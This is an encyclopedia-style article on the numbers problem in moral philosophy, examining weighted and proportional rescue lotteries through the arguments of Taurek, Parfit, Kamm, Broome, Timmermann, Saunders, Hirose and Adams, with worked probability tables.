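# The weighted lottery in the numbers problem: giving each group a chance of rescue in proportion to its size

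## What is the numbers problem, and what does a weighted lottery propose?

The numbers problem is a question in moral philosophy about whom to save when a rescuer can reach only one of several groups of people in danger. The groups differ only in size. Everyone in them will die without help, and all are strangers to whom the rescuer has no special obligations. Philosophers often discuss the problem in terms of claims, where a claim is a person's moral entitlement to be considered for rescue. In the standard case all the claims are equally strong, and philosophers disagree about how the rescuer should respond to equal claims when it is impossible to satisfy them all.

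Most philosophers think the rescuer ought to save the larger group, a view known as saving the greater number. A minority prefers an equal-chance lottery, such as a coin flip, which gives each group the same chance of rescue whatever its size. The weighted lottery falls between the two, because it leaves the choice to chance but gives a larger group a greater chance.

### Taurek's argument

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, framed the debate with a case from Philippa Foot. Someone has a supply of a life-saving drug, and six people will die without it. One, David, needs all of it, while the other five need only a fifth each.

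Taurek questions the obvious argument that the drug's owner should save the five because five deaths are worse than one. He asks for whom they are worse. Each of the five is worse off if David gets the drug, David is worse off if they do, and the rescuer loses nothing either way. Taurek cannot find a further standpoint from which one outcome is simply worse, at least not one he could offer David as a reason for letting him die. He also thinks that if David owned the drug, he could keep it without wronging anybody. And if David may choose his own survival, Taurek argues, a third party with no special obligations may choose it for him.

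Taurek bases this view on a claim about losses. If one of the five dies, his loss is no greater to him because four others die too, and nobody suffers a loss five times the size of David's. Similarly, Taurek argues, many people each having a minor headache does not mean that anyone has a migraine. He therefore compares losses one person at a time, and finds David's loss equal to that of any one of the five. By contrast, if fire threatened five objects in one room and one in another, all of equal value to him, he would save the five because together they are worth five times as much. But a person's loss matters to Taurek chiefly because of what it means to that person, and he sees no way to add up such losses.

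Taurek says he would flip a coin if he had no reason to favour either side. Each of the six then has an even chance of living, which seems to him the best way to express equal concern and respect. He would do the same if the choice were between fifty people and one.

Many later writers have read this as a rule that rescuers must flip coins. Doggett (2014), in *What Would Taurek Do?*, argues that they misread him. Taurek asks what one should do but answers with what he would do, and his arguments show only that the rescuer may save either group. One of them even counts against a duty to flip, since Taurek believes that if David were his friend, he could give David the drug without flipping a coin. Lang and Lawlor (2016), in *Numbers Scepticism, Equal Chances and Pluralism*, also conclude that Taurek argues for something weaker than a duty to equalise chances.

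Both positions have defenders today. *Save the Five*, a recent reply to Taurek, calls those who require the coin flip "randomizing" Taurekians and those who let the rescuer pick either group "simple" Taurekians. The weighted lottery is a rival mainly to the randomizing view, because both start from the idea that the rescuer owes the people in danger a chance but disagree about its size. Simple Taurekians don't need a lottery, since they think the rescuer may just choose.

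### The case for saving the greater number

In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) first objects to Taurek's step from what David may do to what a third party may do. David may save himself because the life at stake is his own. Parfit calls such a permission agent-relative, and it does not pass to a bystander who would lose nothing by saving the five. Without that restriction, Taurek's principle has odd consequences. Most people would allow a man to keep his own arm even if giving it up would save a stranger's life. On Taurek's principle, a bystander could then save the man's arm and let the stranger die, even if the bystander would lose nothing by saving the life. Taurek accepts this result, but Parfit expects that few others will.

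Parfit then argues that suffering can be added up across people. A person can sensibly judge that fifty minor headaches over a lifetime would be worse than one migraine, meaning that they would involve more suffering. Parfit thinks "more suffering" means the same when the fifty headaches belong to fifty people, even though no single person feels the total. Taurek might still insist that the extra suffering, though real, does not make the outcome worse. That is a moral claim rather than one about arithmetic, and Parfit could think of nobody else who held it except perhaps C. S. Lewis.

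This does not quite defeat Taurek's position. Lawlor (2006), in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, thinks Taurek's arguments are bad but still describes a stalemate, because an argument that assumes two deaths are worse than one will not persuade someone who denies it.

Taurek closed his paper by doubting that a policy of saving the larger number could reflect equal concern for everyone. Parfit's most quoted reply is that equal concern is the reason for the policy: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." A rescuer who saves the five gives each of them the same weight as David, and there are more of them. This seems right as a defence against the charge of favouritism, but it is less clear that it settles what to do. A rescuer could also count each person once by giving each an equal share of the chances. The five would then have five shares between them, so more would still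 count for more, but David would have some chance of rescue.

Parfit grants in a footnote that there is a case for flipping a coin between David and the five, but he believes the five lives outweigh it. Lawlor gives chances more weight. He thinks giving people a chance and saving more people are both valuable, and that the balance between them shifts with the numbers. He would not flip a coin between one person and a million, but he would be inclined to flip one between a million people and a million and one, since the one extra life has to be weighed against a chance for a million people.

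Saving the greater number can also be justified without adding up losses, and Taurek saw part of this argument. He imagines a volcanic island with a large crowd at the north end, a handful of people in the south and one evacuation ship. If the islanders had bought the ship together without knowing where each would be in an emergency, they might all have agreed to send it to the larger crowd, because that policy gives each of them the best chance of rescue. *Save the Five* develops this idea with a case in which six people are about to be split between two islands, one person on one and five on the other. A die has already determined who will be alone, but nobody knows the result. Sending the ship to the larger island gives each person a five-in-six chance of rescue. A rescuer who considered the six separately, asking only what would be best for that person, would therefore choose the larger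 island in each case.

Taurek worried that such agreements fail people who know their own position. Islanders who know they live in the sparsely populated south gain much less from the policy than the northerners do. A Taurekian can say the same about David once everyone knows he is the one on his own. *Save the Five* argues that this retreat fails to protect Taurek's verdict on the original case, which involves strangers. Those who find the retreat reasonable still need a procedure that gives David something and also takes the five into account.

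### How the lottery works

A weighted lottery, in the broad sense, is any lottery that gives a larger group a greater chance than a smaller one. A rule that always gave the larger group a 60% chance would qualify. Nearly all the discussion concerns the proportional lottery, in which a group's chance equals its share of all the people in danger. With two groups of *m* and *n* people who have no members in common, the chances are

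*m*/(*m* + *n*) for the first group and *n*/(*m* + *n*) for the second.

When a rescuer can save either David or five other people, Lawlor suggests rolling a die. The rescuer saves David if it lands on 1 and the five if it lands on any number from 2 to 6.

The weighted lottery is almost as old as the debate. Later writers credit it to Kavka's *The numbers should count* (1979), and F. M. Kamm and Jens Timmermann have since developed their own versions.

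In Taurek's case the three procedures compare as follows.

| Procedure | Chance for each of the five | David's chance | Lives saved on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Proportional lottery | 5/6 | 1/6 | about 4.33 |
| Saving the greater number | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The averages describe what would happen over many repetitions; on any one occasion the rescuer saves either five people or one. For the proportional lottery the sum is (5/6 × 5) + (1/6 × 1) = 26/6. In general it saves

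(*m*² + *n*²)/(*m* + *n*)

people on average, against (*m* + *n*)/2 for the coin.

If *m* is the size of the larger group and *n* the size of the smaller, the proportional lottery saves on average *n*(*m* − *n*)/(*m* + *n*) fewer people than saving the greater number does. In Taurek's case the difference is two-thirds of a life. It is always less than *n*, however large the other group becomes. For a coin flip, the average difference is (*m* − *n*)/2, which grows without limit as *m* increases. With one person against a million, the coin flip saves almost half a million fewer people on average than saving the larger group does, and the proportional lottery saves just under one fewer.

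Averages do not remove the worry about extreme cases, though. Lawlor asks what happens if the one person wins against the million. The odds are a million to one against it, but if it happens, the rescuer has to let a million people die, or the lottery was pointless. Lawlor thinks the rescuer should have saved the million outright. He admits that he has little more to say to anyone whose intuitions differ from his.

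### Why each person makes a difference

The main attraction of the lottery is how it responds to each additional person in danger, as Adams (2020) explains in *The Disrespectfulness of Weighted Survival Lotteries*. If someone matters morally, it seems that her being in danger ought to make some difference to what the rescuer should do. Kamm and T. M. Scanlon use this point against the coin flip, and Adams shows that it is also a problem for saving the greater number. He cites Ben Saunders as a defender of the weighted lottery, which appears to avoid both problems, though Adams himself ultimately rejects it.

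To illustrate this, the table starts with one person on each side, adds people one at a time, and gives the first group's chance of rescue at each step.

| First group against second | Coin flip | Proportional lottery | Saving the greater number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% (a tie, so a coin flip) |
| 2 against 1 | 50% | 67% | 100% |
| 3 against 1 | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| 3 against 2 | 50% | 60% | 100% |

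If the rescuer flips a coin, none of the three newcomers affects what he does. If he saves the greater number, only the first newcomer does, by breaking the tie. The third member of the larger group has little reason to complain about this, since she will be rescued anyway. The newcomer in the smaller group has a stronger complaint, because she is left to die and the rescuer does exactly what he would have done if she had not been there.

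A supporter of saving the greater number can answer that he did count her. She did not change the result, but she would have if the numbers on the other side had been different. But someone who flips a coin can say much the same. The second person in a group adds nothing to its chance, but if she had been there alone, the rescuer would have had to flip the coin because of her. If a hypothetical difference is enough, the coin passes the test too, and the complaint against it fails. If the difference has to be actual, saving the greater number fails along with the coin, and only the proportional lottery passes.

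The pattern in the table holds for groups of any size. Adding one person to a group of *m* facing a group of *n* raises its chance from *m*/(*m* + *n*) to (*m* + 1)/(*m* + *n* + 1). The increase is

*n*/[(*m* + *n*)(*m* + *n* + 1)],

which is above zero whenever there is anyone in the other group. It does shrink as the group grows. The second member of the first group adds about 17 percentage points and the third adds about 8, because more people are now dividing the same total.

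Each newcomer changes the chances when she arrives, but the effects of several arrivals may cancel out. When the groups grow from 2 against 1 to 4 against 2, the larger group's chance rises from 67% to 75% and then 80% as its two new members arrive, and falls back to 67% when the other group gains one. Three more people are in danger, but the odds are the same as before. The odds depend on the ratio between the groups, not on their absolute size, and Adams bases his case against the lottery on this feature.

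## Why did Kamm consider proportional chances, and why not simply save more people?

F. M. Kamm arrived at proportional chances by objecting to the coin flip. In "Equal Treatment and Equal Chances" (1985) and the first volume of *Morality, Mortality* (1993), she describes a form of equal concern that requires a rescuer to count each person's preference about who survives. In the main passage, which Muñoz (2024) quotes in *Each Counts for One*, Kamm writes that we have not counted a person's preference if it "makes no difference in the process of deciding" what to do, although taking notice of it could have helped him.

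A coin toss fails this test because its odds stay the same however many people join one side. Walden (2014), in *The Aid That Leaves Something to Chance*, imagines the two groups on separate islands and takes Kamm's point to be that tossing a coin shows equal respect to the islands rather than to the people on them.

Kamm asks whether each person's preference affects the process of deciding, and her procedure of proportional chances passes this test. Everyone in danger starts with an equal share of the chances, and people whom the rescuer can reach together pool their shares, a step that Iwao Hirose has challenged. Each person's preference then moves the odds towards the outcome she wants. A lottery with different odds is a different process, even if it picks the same group. Walden notes that several writers have concluded that Kamm's argument against tossing a coin also supports drawing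 lots among the people in danger.

Kamm does not recommend the lottery, though. Cureton (2009), in *Degrees of Fairness and Proportional Chances*, credits her with several arguments for proportional chances but names only Dan Brock and Jens Timmermann as explicitly endorsing the idea. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, says she describes three procedures for choosing between five people and one, and considers each of them fair. Doggett (2009), in *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon’s Arguments Against Taurek*, thinks Kamm and T. M. Scanlon both accept that the weighted lottery is fair but deny that the rescuer should hold one. So Kamm seems to think that proportional chances are fair but that the rescuer should simply save the larger group.

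### Balancing one person against another

Kamm's case for saving the larger group rests on balancing. The rescuer pairs each person on one side with a person on the other. Because their claims are equally strong, the members of each pair offset each other, and anyone left over decides the matter. In Taurek's case, David offsets one of the five, and the other four decide the choice in favour of their group. With three people against two, the one person left over is enough to decide it.

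Scanlon argues similarly in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). If only one person is in danger, the rescuer must save her. If a second person elsewhere has an equal claim, the rescuer may save either one. Scanlon thinks that if one person's claim can change the rescuer's duty in this way, a third person's claim must at least be able to break the tie.

Balancing works like a majority vote in which everyone votes for her own rescue. This helps Kamm answer the complaint of a newcomer who joins the smaller group without changing the outcome. As Muñoz interprets her, Kamm requires a preference to make a difference only where the two sides would otherwise tie. Suppose David is alone in the north and fifty-one people are in the south. If one of the southerners had been with David instead, the rescuer should still have gone south.

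Muñoz objects that even this demand goes beyond equality. He borrows two conditions from voting theory. Anonymity means that the result never changes when voters swap preferences with each other, so nobody's vote has special power. Responsiveness means that if two options tie, one voter changing sides breaks the tie. Majority rule meets both conditions. A unanimity rule gives everyone the same veto, but it meets only Anonymity. If David wants one thing and fifty-one people want another, neither option wins, and neither wins if one of the fifty-one joins David.

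Muñoz argues that Taurek's view resembles the unanimity rule because no group, however large, can outvote a single person on the other side. Balancing therefore refutes Taurek's view only if equality requires Responsiveness, and Muñoz finds no good argument that it does. He adds that a supporter of unanimity could point out that the rule gives each person a different power, that of turning a defeat into a tie.

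Kamm's principle is still plausible, but she cannot derive it from equal concern alone. Supporters of the proportional lottery also face a problem, because flipping a coin satisfies Anonymity just as their procedure does. If treating people as equals requires only Anonymity, they cannot object that a coin flip treats people unequally. They have to defend sensitivity to each additional person as a separate ideal.

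It is also unclear what balancing is. Doggett considers whether it is a procedure the rescuer must carry out, but a rescuer who knows the numbers already knows the result. Perhaps instead the opposing reasons cancel out and disappear. Then, if Alan is on one side and Bob and Christine are on the other, Christine's presence somehow removes the reason to save Bob. Doggett finds it more natural to think that the reasons to save Bob and Christine add up and outweigh the reason to save Alan.

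Doggett tests this interpretation with a case in which Fred and George will both die without a drug, and the rescuer has enough for only one of them. George needs slightly less than Fred, and the leftover drug would save Helga's finger. If reasons on the same side add up, the rescuer must save George. Doggett thinks the rescuer may still save Fred, and Kamm agrees, because denying Fred his chance for so small a benefit would fail to respect him. But she has to explain why a life adds to the reasons on one side and a finger does not. Doggett suspects that people call a loss big enough to count only after deciding which group the rescuer should save. In *Aggregation and two moral methods*, Kamm (2005) returns to what balancing and tie-breaking mean in different types of case, partly in response to criticism from Michael Otsuka.

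Other people seem to share the intuition about small benefits. *Fair Chances vs. Better Outcomes in Complex Moral Trade-Offs* (2026) describes an experiment with 309 participants. When saving one of two endangered people would also spare a third person a mild headache, 65.4% chose to flip a coin between the two, but only 36.6% did so when the extra benefit was larger. Only one life could be saved in either case, and participants were not offered a weighted lottery, so the results do not show what they would do with unequal numbers of lives.

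Kamm has another argument for counting numbers that does not rely on balancing. It is worse if Bob and Cait die than if only Bob dies, because it is worse for Cait and no better for anyone else. Since Al's death is as bad as Bob's, it is also worse if Bob and Cait die than if only Al dies.

Lawlor expects Taurek to reject the first step of Kamm's argument. Taurek would save Cait for her own sake, without agreeing that two deaths are worse than one. Muñoz instead questions the substitution, because two deaths can be comparable without being interchangeable. Saving Cait as well as Bob makes nobody worse off, whereas saving the two of them rather than Al means that Al dies. Even if Kamm's argument succeeds, it shows only which outcome is better. A supporter of the lottery can accept that and still think the rescuer owes Al a chance.

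### Has chance already done its work?

Scanlon's objection to lotteries addresses this position. He concedes that a weighted lottery takes everyone into account. But the lottery favours the larger group because each member's presence counts towards saving her. If the rescuer therefore has a stronger reason to save that group, he can act on it directly. The person left behind cannot call this unfair, since the rescuer has already given full weight to the importance of saving her. Scanlon writes that there is then no reason to "reshuffle the moral deck". Doggett takes him to mean that a lottery lets people make the wrong kind of difference, because Christine's danger is a reason to save her rather than a reason to settle her fate in a particular way.

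This is a good reply to anyone who weights the lottery only to show that every life matters. It is less effective against someone who thinks that people with equal claims are entitled to some chance of rescue, because that person will deny that the rescuer has given the loser everything he owed her.

Ben Saunders takes the metaphor more literally. Reshuffling is pointless only if someone has already shuffled the cards, so he asks whether chance really did decide who is in which group. Suppose a ship carrying five people breaks up in a storm. Four reach the lifeboat and one ends up alone in the water, and each of the five was equally likely to be that one. A policy of saving the greater number gives each of them an 80% chance of survival in advance. With a proportional lottery, each person's chance is

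(4/5 × 4/5) + (1/5 × 1/5) = 17/25, or 68%.

All five would prefer the policy of saving the greater number, because here the lottery lowers everyone's chance of rescue.

Now suppose that David is a fisherman who always sails alone, while the other four are holidaymakers who only go out together. David knows before he leaves harbour that if both boats get into trouble, the rescuer will save the other four, so he never had an 80% chance of rescue. Saunders thinks there may be a case for a lottery here, though he admits that rescuers would struggle to tell the two kinds of case apart. He also recognises that a general policy of saving the greater number could still be in David's interest over a lifetime, since David may one day be among the majority in a burning building or need a scarce medicine along with many others.

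Walden extends the idea of an earlier lottery. He imagines a ranger who knows only that three people are on one island and two are on another. As far as the ranger can tell, each of the five has a three-in-five chance of being on the larger island. Walden argues that treating the people there as the winners is as fair as drawing names. The chances become one or zero once the ranger sees who is where. But the chances in a coin flip also depend on ignorance, because physical laws govern how a coin lands just as they govern where castaways end up.

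In the fisherman example, David may already have had his chance if fairness depends on what the rescuer knows, but he never had one if it depends on the prospects he actually faced. Walden also acknowledges that one could equally well declare the people on the smaller island the winners, and that only the numbers seem to favour choosing the larger island. His argument can therefore defend saving the greater number against a charge of unfairness, but it does not explain why the numbers matter.

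### Broome on fairness and the greater good

Broome rejects Kamm's arguments for all three of her procedures. He thinks that the coin is the only fair one, but that the rescuer should not use it. For cases in which all claims are equally strong, *Treating Broome Fairly* reduces his theory of fairness to the single principle of treating equal claims equally. Fairness in this sense is comparative, so nobody can tell whether David was treated fairly without knowing how the others fared.

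Taken strictly, the principle would have the rescuer save nobody if he could not save everyone, but Broome does not recommend that. He thinks that when people with equal claims cannot all have a good, an equal chance of it gives each of them "a sort of surrogate satisfaction" (quoted by Walden). A coin flip gives everyone in Taurek's case an equal chance, while the proportional lottery gives David a smaller chance than the others, even though his claim is as strong as theirs.

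Broome supports weighted lotteries in other cases, but he weights them by the strength of people's claims rather than the size of groups. If Ann's claim to a single dose of medicine were twice as strong as Ben's, she would get a two-thirds chance and he would get one-third. When all the claims are equal, the weights are equal too, so Broome's endorsement of weighted lotteries does not support Kamm's procedure of proportional chances.

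Nien-hê Hsieh, Alan Strudler and David Wasserman doubt that chances can substitute for rescue. Muñoz discusses their case of a commander who can send armour to an outpost with one soldier or to an outpost with five. They argue that the commander owes the soldiers armour, and that a chance of a good is not itself a good. Since he cannot equip everyone, they say, he should come as close to equality as he can by equipping the five.

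Muñoz replies that they have built a preference for spreading goods widely into their idea of equality. One way to measure inequality is to add up the differences between every pair of people. By that measure the two distributions are equally unequal, because there are five unequal pairs whether one soldier has armour or five do.

Broome can reach the same practical conclusion without redefining equality. He thinks the rescuer should save the five without a lottery because the greater good outweighs the unfairness to David. On his view, the proportional lottery is less fair than a coin toss and does less good than saving the five. It could still be the best compromise between fairness and doing good, depending on how much unfairness is worth accepting to save another life.

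### One person against a million

Any such compromise is hardest to defend when the numbers are extreme, since one person might win against a million. Saunders answers that every lottery carries this risk, and that weighting reduces it from one-half to about one in a million. The procedure is meant to give the smaller group a chance, so a critic who objects that the one person might win is objecting to lotteries as such. Saunders then says the defender can either share Taurek's doubts about whether a million deaths are worse than one, or accept that they are worse and let the greater good override fairness.

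Someone who refuses to add up losses can consistently choose the first option, because each of the million loses only the tiny chance that the lottery gives to the one. But most people will find this a poor reason to risk so many lives. The second option is more plausible, but it amounts to giving up the lottery in extreme cases, so the defender has to say when the greater good takes priority.

Lawlor holds that lives and chances both matter. Lang and Lawlor develop this view into what they call pluralism, on which neither value reduces to the other. They argue that Taurek's own reasons for flipping a coin point toward pluralism. Suppose a rescuer can save either Catherine or both Jules and Jim. From Jules's point of view alone, a 50% chance is better than nothing and worse than certainty, but nothing makes it the right amount. It is right only because Catherine and Jim have the same chance.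 The case for the coin therefore depends on comparing people, and Taurek cannot dismiss the number of survivors just because no single person benefits from two rescues.

In their analogy, someone has made six people one promise each, all equally important, and can keep either five of the promises or only the sixth. It makes sense to keep the five, even though no one person received all five.

The proportional lottery comes close to Lawlor's verdicts both when the groups are nearly equal in size and when one is vastly larger. With a million people against a million and one, where he leans towards tossing a coin, it gives the larger group a 50.000025% chance. With a million against one, it gives the million about a 99.9999% chance. The views differ more in cases such as five against one, where a pluralist still has to say how much a chance of rescue is worth.

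Cureton shows that there is an answer that yields exactly proportional chances. He uses the term "fairness function" for a measure of how good different degrees of fairness are, and argues that at least one such function implies the proportional lottery. It is easy to construct an example. Let *p* be the chance that the rescuer gives to a larger group of *m* people, with *n* people in the smaller group. Measure unfairness by how far each person's chance is from one-half, square that distance, and add up the results for everyone. If a unit of unfairness is as bad as the loss of one life, the rescuer should choose the *p* that makes

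*pm* + (1 − *p*)*n* − (*m* + *n*)(*p* − 1/2)²

as large as possible. The first two terms give the average number of survivors, and the last subtracts the cost of unfairness. The best value is *p* = *m*/(*m* + *n*), the proportional chance.

This shows very little about what rescuers should do, because the answer depends on how heavily unfairness counts. In Taurek's case, the formula gives the five a five-in-six chance. If unfairness counted twice as much, the best chance to give them would fall to two-thirds, and if it counted half as much, the rescuer should save them outright. Someone who values both fairness and lives can consistently favour proportional chances, but she needs a separate argument for giving the two values the exact weights that produce those chances.

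## Is it fairer to draw one person's name than to weigh the groups?

Timmermann (2004), in *The Individualist Lottery*, arrives at proportional chances without putting a price on either fairness or lives. His procedure has three steps.

1. The rescuer gives everyone in danger one ticket, and every ticket has the same chance of winning.
2. He draws one ticket and sets out to save the person who holds it.
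3. He also saves anyone else he can save along with the winner.

In Taurek's case there are six tickets, so David has a 1/6 chance of winning. If one of the other five wins, the rescuer gives the rest of the drug to her four companions. Each of the five therefore has a 1/6 chance of winning the draw but a 5/6 chance of living.

Taurek refused to add up the losses of different people, and Timmermann's rescuer never has to. He draws one name from six individuals rather than comparing David with a group of five. He considers the winner's companions only after the draw, when helping them no longer competes with helping David. Walden describes the rescuer as heading for an island to save one person, finding others there, and taking on a duty to save them too. Tank, Wendler and Carstensen-Mainka (2024), in *Absolute Fairness and Weighted Lotteries*, note that the procedure doesn't use groups, although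 its results match those of other proportional lotteries when no one belongs to more than one group.

Timmermann calls his lottery "practically, but not philosophically, equivalent" to the proportional lottery, in a passage Adams quotes. Timmermann's rescuer never assigns a chance to a group. The five have a 5/6 chance only because five people with one ticket each happen to be in the same place.

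It is not obvious why this difference should matter to anyone in danger. Suppose there are two people on each side. A coin flip gives all four the same chance of rescue as Timmermann's draw does, but it doesn't give each person a separate chance of being picked. Huseby (2011), in *Spinning the Wheel or Tossing a Coin?*, reads Timmermann as valuing this individual chance, which would make it somehow wrong to flip a coin even between equal groups. Huseby finds that view overly formalistic.

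### Can people combine their chances?

In *Moral Aggregation*, Iwao Hirose argues that the rescuer should give the drug directly to the five. He has two objections to proportional chances, both about a case where a rescuer can save either A alone or B and C together. In Kamm's procedure, B and C pool their one-third chances, so the pair has a 2/3 chance of rescue and A has 1/3.

Hirose objects that pooling starts with equal chances and ends with unequal ones. If each person is due a one-third chance, B and C should not end up with two-thirds each while A still has one-third. Without pooling, the rescuer would have a one-third chance each of saving A, saving B and C together, and saving nobody. Everyone would then have an equal chance, but a third of the time the rescuer would let all three die when he could have saved at least one.

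To remove this waste, he should raise everyone's chance equally as far as possible. Since B and C live or die together, the highest equal chance he can give A and the pair is 1/2, which is Taurek's coin flip. The waste is worse with larger groups. With David and the five, unpooled chances of 1/6 on each side would mean saving nobody two-thirds of the time.

Timmermann can answer that he gave everyone an equal chance of being drawn and never promised equal chances of rescue. B has a better chance of rescue than A only because B can also be saved if C's name is drawn, just as C can be saved if B's is. But A may have little reason to care that her name was as likely to be drawn as B's if her chance of living is half as large.

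In *From Choice to Chance?*, Henning describes someone in danger who learns that the rescuer will either flip a coin between her and another person or save whoever's name he wrote down earlier. If she thinks the paper is as likely to carry her name as the other person's, she has no reason to hope for the coin. Henning concludes that chances matter to people only through the prospect of getting what they need, and are not an extra good. If so, equal tickets are no consolation to A. They can matter only as part of how the rescuer treats people, which is Ben Saunders's view. He understands fairness as equal consideration, which may leave people with unequal prospects.

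Hirose also doubts that rescuers should share out chances at all. If flipping a coin were enough to show equal concern, someone with two loaves for two hungry people could fairly flip one coin for both loaves, although each person should obviously get one. Saunders replies that there are better lotteries for this case. Flipping separately for each loaf gives a 50% chance that both people eat. Drawing names without putting the first winner's name back guarantees that both eat, and the name should stay out because someone who already has a loaf no longer has an equal claim to the second. When the rescuer can't divide the good itself, as with A, B and C, Saunders thinks it is natural to divide the chances.

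### Drawing the name of the person to abandon

Hirose's other objection is that the rescuer, who can't save everyone, could use the same tickets to pick someone he will not save. If he draws B's or C's name, he abandons both, because they share the same fate. He draws A's name only a third of the time, so A has a 2/3 chance of rescue and B and C have 1/3. Hirose calls this an inverse lottery. In Taurek's case, it would give David a 5/6 chance of getting the drug. Nobody supports this procedure, but every ticket has an equal chance of being drawn, and Hirose sees no principled reason to draw for rescue rather than for abandonment. Walden makes the same objection to Timmermann's lottery.

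The two draws treat C differently, though. When B wins Timmermann's draw, saving C as well makes nobody worse off, because the rescuer is already leaving A behind. When B loses the inverse draw, C has not lost yet. The rescuer could still save either A or C, so abandoning C at this point makes her suffer for B's bad luck.

In a reply along these lines, Saunders points out that Hirose's objections rely on opposite assumptions, since one forbids pooling and the other needs it. He therefore gives up pooling. In his version, the rescuer strikes out names one at a time until he can save everyone who remains.

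| First name out | Second name out | Whom the rescuer saves | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | not needed | B and C | 1/3 |
| B | A | C alone | 1/6 |
| B | C | A | 1/6 |
| C | A | B alone | 1/6 |
| C | B | A | 1/6 |

A has a 1/3 chance of surviving. B and C have a 1/3 chance of both surviving, and each has a 1/6 chance of surviving alone.

When B or C survives alone, the rescuer leaves behind someone he could save on the same trip. Saunders thinks it would be "fetishistic" to do this just because her name came up earlier, when he could not save everyone. He adds that if A suddenly teleported across to join B and C, nobody would leave her there either. So whenever B or C wins, the rescuer should save both, which brings the chances back to 1/3 for A and 2/3 each for B and C.

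Saunders works through only this case and leaves open whether the result is always proportional, but it is for separate groups. With groups of *m* and *n* people, the rescuer puts all the names in a random order and strikes them out from the front until the remaining names all belong to one group. He then saves that whole group. The last name in the order is never struck out, so the group that contains it always wins. Each of the *m* + *n* people is equally likely to be last, so the group of *m* has a chance of *m*/(*m* + *n*).

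If the rescuer strikes out names at random until one is left, each person is equally likely to be the last. This is therefore a slower way of holding Timmermann's draw, and Walden himself lists drawing every name and declaring the last one the winner among the ways to run a lottery. The procedure becomes the inverse lottery only if the rescuer stops after one name and abandons that person's companions as well.

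### Does the final step count lives?

Even Taurek could save C along with B for C's own sake, because she gains and nobody loses. Saving her also looks like a concession to numbers, and Saunders allows that description. A better outcome may justify a little unfairness, or fairness may itself require the rescuer to satisfy every claim he can once the conflict is over, but the case for saving C doesn't need either of these stronger claims.

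However, the step turns out to be essential to the whole argument, as a comparison with the coin flip shows.

| Procedure | A's chance | B's chance | C's chance | Lives saved on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always strike out two names | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Stop once the conflict is over | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | about 1.33 |
| Stop, and save the winner's companion too | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | about 1.67 |
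| Flip a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.5 |

Saunders calls the procedure in the second row fair and says that A has no ground for complaint. But A could ask why the rescuer didn't flip a coin, which would have raised her chance to 1/2 without lowering B's or C's. The same is true for larger groups. Before the final step, a person survives only if her name comes after every name in the other group. If the other group has *n* members, her chance is 1/(*n* + 1), which is never more than the 1/2 she would get from a coin flip.

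Only the final step answers A's complaint, because it gives B and C more than the coin would. Choosing between the lottery and the coin then involves a real conflict, since moving from the coin to the lottery lowers A's chance of rescue from one-half to one-third and raises B's and C's from one-half to two-thirds. Someone who refuses to add up gains and losses can't defend this move by saying that two people gain and only one loses. Harmless improvements lead to proportional chances if the rescuer starts from equal thirds, but they don't explain why he should start there rather than from the coin.

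A supporter of the lottery needs a different reason, and the best candidate is that each person should have an equal influence on the draw. Tank and colleagues treat this as the central requirement of fairness between people with equal claims, and think supporters of weighted lotteries agree on it. The coin toss does not meet this requirement, because A alone has as much influence as B and C together.

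Huseby grants that Timmermann's lottery is arguably the best solution at letting each person make a difference, but he thinks that people who set consequences aside should flip a coin if they have to use chance at all. Lotteries appeal more than the coin partly because they usually save the larger group, and someone who rejects appeals to outcomes can't count that as an advantage. Huseby believes that even non-consequentialists have reason to save the larger group outright in most situations. The lottery's supporters therefore have to defend equal influence directly as an ideal, because they can't establish it by appealing to equal prospects or harmless improvements.

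### John and the rocks

Timmermann's lottery and the proportional lottery can give different results when the rescuer miscounts. Adams imagines that John sees one person stranded on one rock and two on another, and can save only one group. He holds a proportional lottery, and the first rock, which has a 1/3 chance, wins. As he swims towards it, he notices a third person on the second rock. He holds a new lottery with chances of 1/4 and 3/4, and the second rock wins. On the way there, he notices one more person on each rock, so there are now two people on the first and four on the second.

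All six people were there from the start. John overlooked three of them when he held his first lottery, but by luck it gave each rock the right chance, because two against four is the same ratio as one against two. Adams thinks the most plausible form of the weighted lottery requires a rescuer to respect the result of any correctly weighted draw, even if he overlooked some people when he held it. John must therefore turn round and save the two people on the first rock.

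A moment earlier, the rescuer had to save the people on the second rock, and since then he has only found one more person on each side. Adams argues that this can't reverse the rescuer's duty. Under Adams's Anti-Transformation Requirement, if a rescuer has most reason to save one group, adding one equally important person to each group can't immediately give him most reason to save the other. That could happen only if one newcomer had a stronger claim than the other. At most, the rescuer might have to hold another lottery.

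The principle requires less than Kamm and Scanlon's balancing argument, which would leave John's duty as it was, so supporters of lotteries can accept it without giving up their view. John would also satisfy it by following either rival procedure. He could always save the greater number, which would mean swimming to the second rock throughout, or he could flip a coin once and keep to the result.

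The weak point in Adams's argument is his assumption that the first draw still binds John. He defends it by asking what the proportional lottery is for. If its purpose is to give each group the right chance, the first draw achieved that. If it also matters who was in the draw, Adams doesn't see why a proportional lottery is ever enough, or why the rescuer shouldn't always use Timmermann's procedure.

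A supporter can reply that John should draw again with all six names. Three of the six people had no ticket in his first draw, so on Timmermann's view its result doesn't determine whom he should save, however accurate the odds were. He may still end up swimming back to the first rock, but only as a result of the new lottery, which Adams's principle allows. Adams agrees that Timmermann's version requires the new draw, so his case refutes only a lottery that treats correct odds as sufficient. Giving each person her own ticket avoids the problem, though it seemed formalistic when there were two people on each side.

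### When does a draw bind?

The rescuer can't be free to draw again whenever he likes. Henning points out that a lottery gives someone a 50% chance only if the odds are even and people treat the result as binding. If someone loses a coin flip and the authorities then declare it void and hold another, she never had the 50% chance that the first flip seemed to offer. John therefore needs a fixed rule, such as holding a new draw only when the last one left somebody out. In his case, that rule gives the first rock a 1/3 chance overall, the same as if the first draw had remained binding.

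People who won an earlier draw may still feel cheated. For example, two sailors fall overboard from a ship with one buoy, and one of them wins a lottery for it. Before anyone throws the buoy, two more sailors fall in. John Broome and Gerard Vong disagree about whether such winners have a real complaint, and Le Blevennec (2023) takes up their dispute in *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries*.

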